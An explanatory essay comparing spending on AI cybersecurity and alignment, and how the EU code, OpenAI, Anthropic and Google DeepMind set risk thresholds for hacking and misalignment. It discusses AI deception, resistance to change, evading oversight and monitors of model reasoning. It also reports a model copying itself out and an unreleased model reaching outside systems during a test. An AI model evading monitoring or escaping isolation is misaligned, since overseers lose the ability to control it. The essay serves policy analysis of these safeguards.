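Neither row gives exactly the figure needed for a comparison. Alignment research is only part of the first row, and its largest known grant this year is $160 million from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, has over £27 million, of which about £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The total also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own alignment research, which may be large.

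The world spends roughly 28 times as much on AI cybersecurity as philanthropists spend on AI safety. A bank buys security because it would bear the losses from a break-in. Almost no company would lose money next quarter by failing to fund alignment research, so the market supplies far less of it. This is a reason to expect good alignment projects to lack money, though the ratio alone doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good if spent on alignment.

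There is little sign in the figures that either field is taking the other's money. Spending on AI cybersecurity doubled in a year, and AI safety philanthropy more than tripled. A hospital's security budget would not otherwise have gone to alignment research. Direct competition is more likely within a single funder. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has one programme for AI model safety, cyber-resilience, protection against biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

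Competition for people looks more serious. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. An engineer who can isolate thousands of agents from the internet would be valuable to both a bank's security team and a misalignment project, but can't work full-time for both.

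### How rules and company policies treat the two risks

Regulators and AI companies have written down which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. None of the main documents treats the choice between long-run and near-term risks as all or nothing. They differ in how concrete they are, meaning how likely two outsiders with the same evidence would be to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

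| Document | Cyber | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | A named risk, but each company sets its own levels | Part of a named risk, loss of control, and again each company sets its own levels |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | No threshold | A threshold based on access, autonomy and capacity for deception |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Two thresholds, based on the attacks a model can carry out | Safeguards, but no separate threshold |
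| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | A threshold based on how much a model helps attackers | Two exploratory thresholds, based on the ability to evade oversight |

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It lists four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs must assess all four, even if it has done good work on one of them. The description of cyber offence mentions automated vulnerability discovery, and loss of control includes misalignment, deception and resistance to being changed.

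Companies must then define measurable levels of risk in terms of capability. Including propensity is optional, so the requirement suits hacking much better than misalignment. The duty to report incidents connects the two risks better, because the serious security breaches that a company must report within five days include a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the most concrete of those in the table. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

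*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the site AI Lab Watch, calls the framework's High threshold "pretty vague" and warns that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. The review is harsher about misalignment. It approves of the attention to models that OpenAI uses internally, but finds the safeguards inadequate and says OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that they work.

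In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Less than two weeks later, the company said it was rewriting its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. This response is some evidence against the complaint that emergencies displace preparation for misalignment, because isolation limits an agent whatever its goals. It is weaker evidence about research into the goals themselves, which an emergency could still delay.

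A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has separate tiers for each of the four risks in the EU code, including loss of control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the opposite gap. It sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for automated research and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none for hacking. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says a developer of such systems should make "a strong argument" that they will not carry out such sabotage. The argument could rest on monitoring, restricted access, and evidence about what the models can do and tend to do.

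Words such as "plausibly" and "strong" leave much to judgement, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numerical criteria, such as AI being able to replace all of its research staff at no more than five times the competitive cost. Even so, Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was increasingly hard to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

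The consequences of crossing a threshold have also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but its decision to withhold Mythos Preview shows that it hasn't neglected hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest risk report, notes that the report has no chapter or formal rating for cyber, yet finds that cyber accounts for more of the changes than anything else. Official categories are therefore a poor guide to where a company's effort goes.

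Google DeepMind's framework covers both risks but is more tentative about misalignment. A model reaches the first misalignment threshold when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. The main safeguard at that level is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The company describes protection against models that could evade such monitoring as a subject for research.

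The cyber thresholds are more concrete largely because hacking skill is easier to test than hidden goals. Companies could still make the misalignment rules firmer by stating in advance which results would delay a release, such as a single unprovoked attack on an outsider during a fixed number of realistic test runs.
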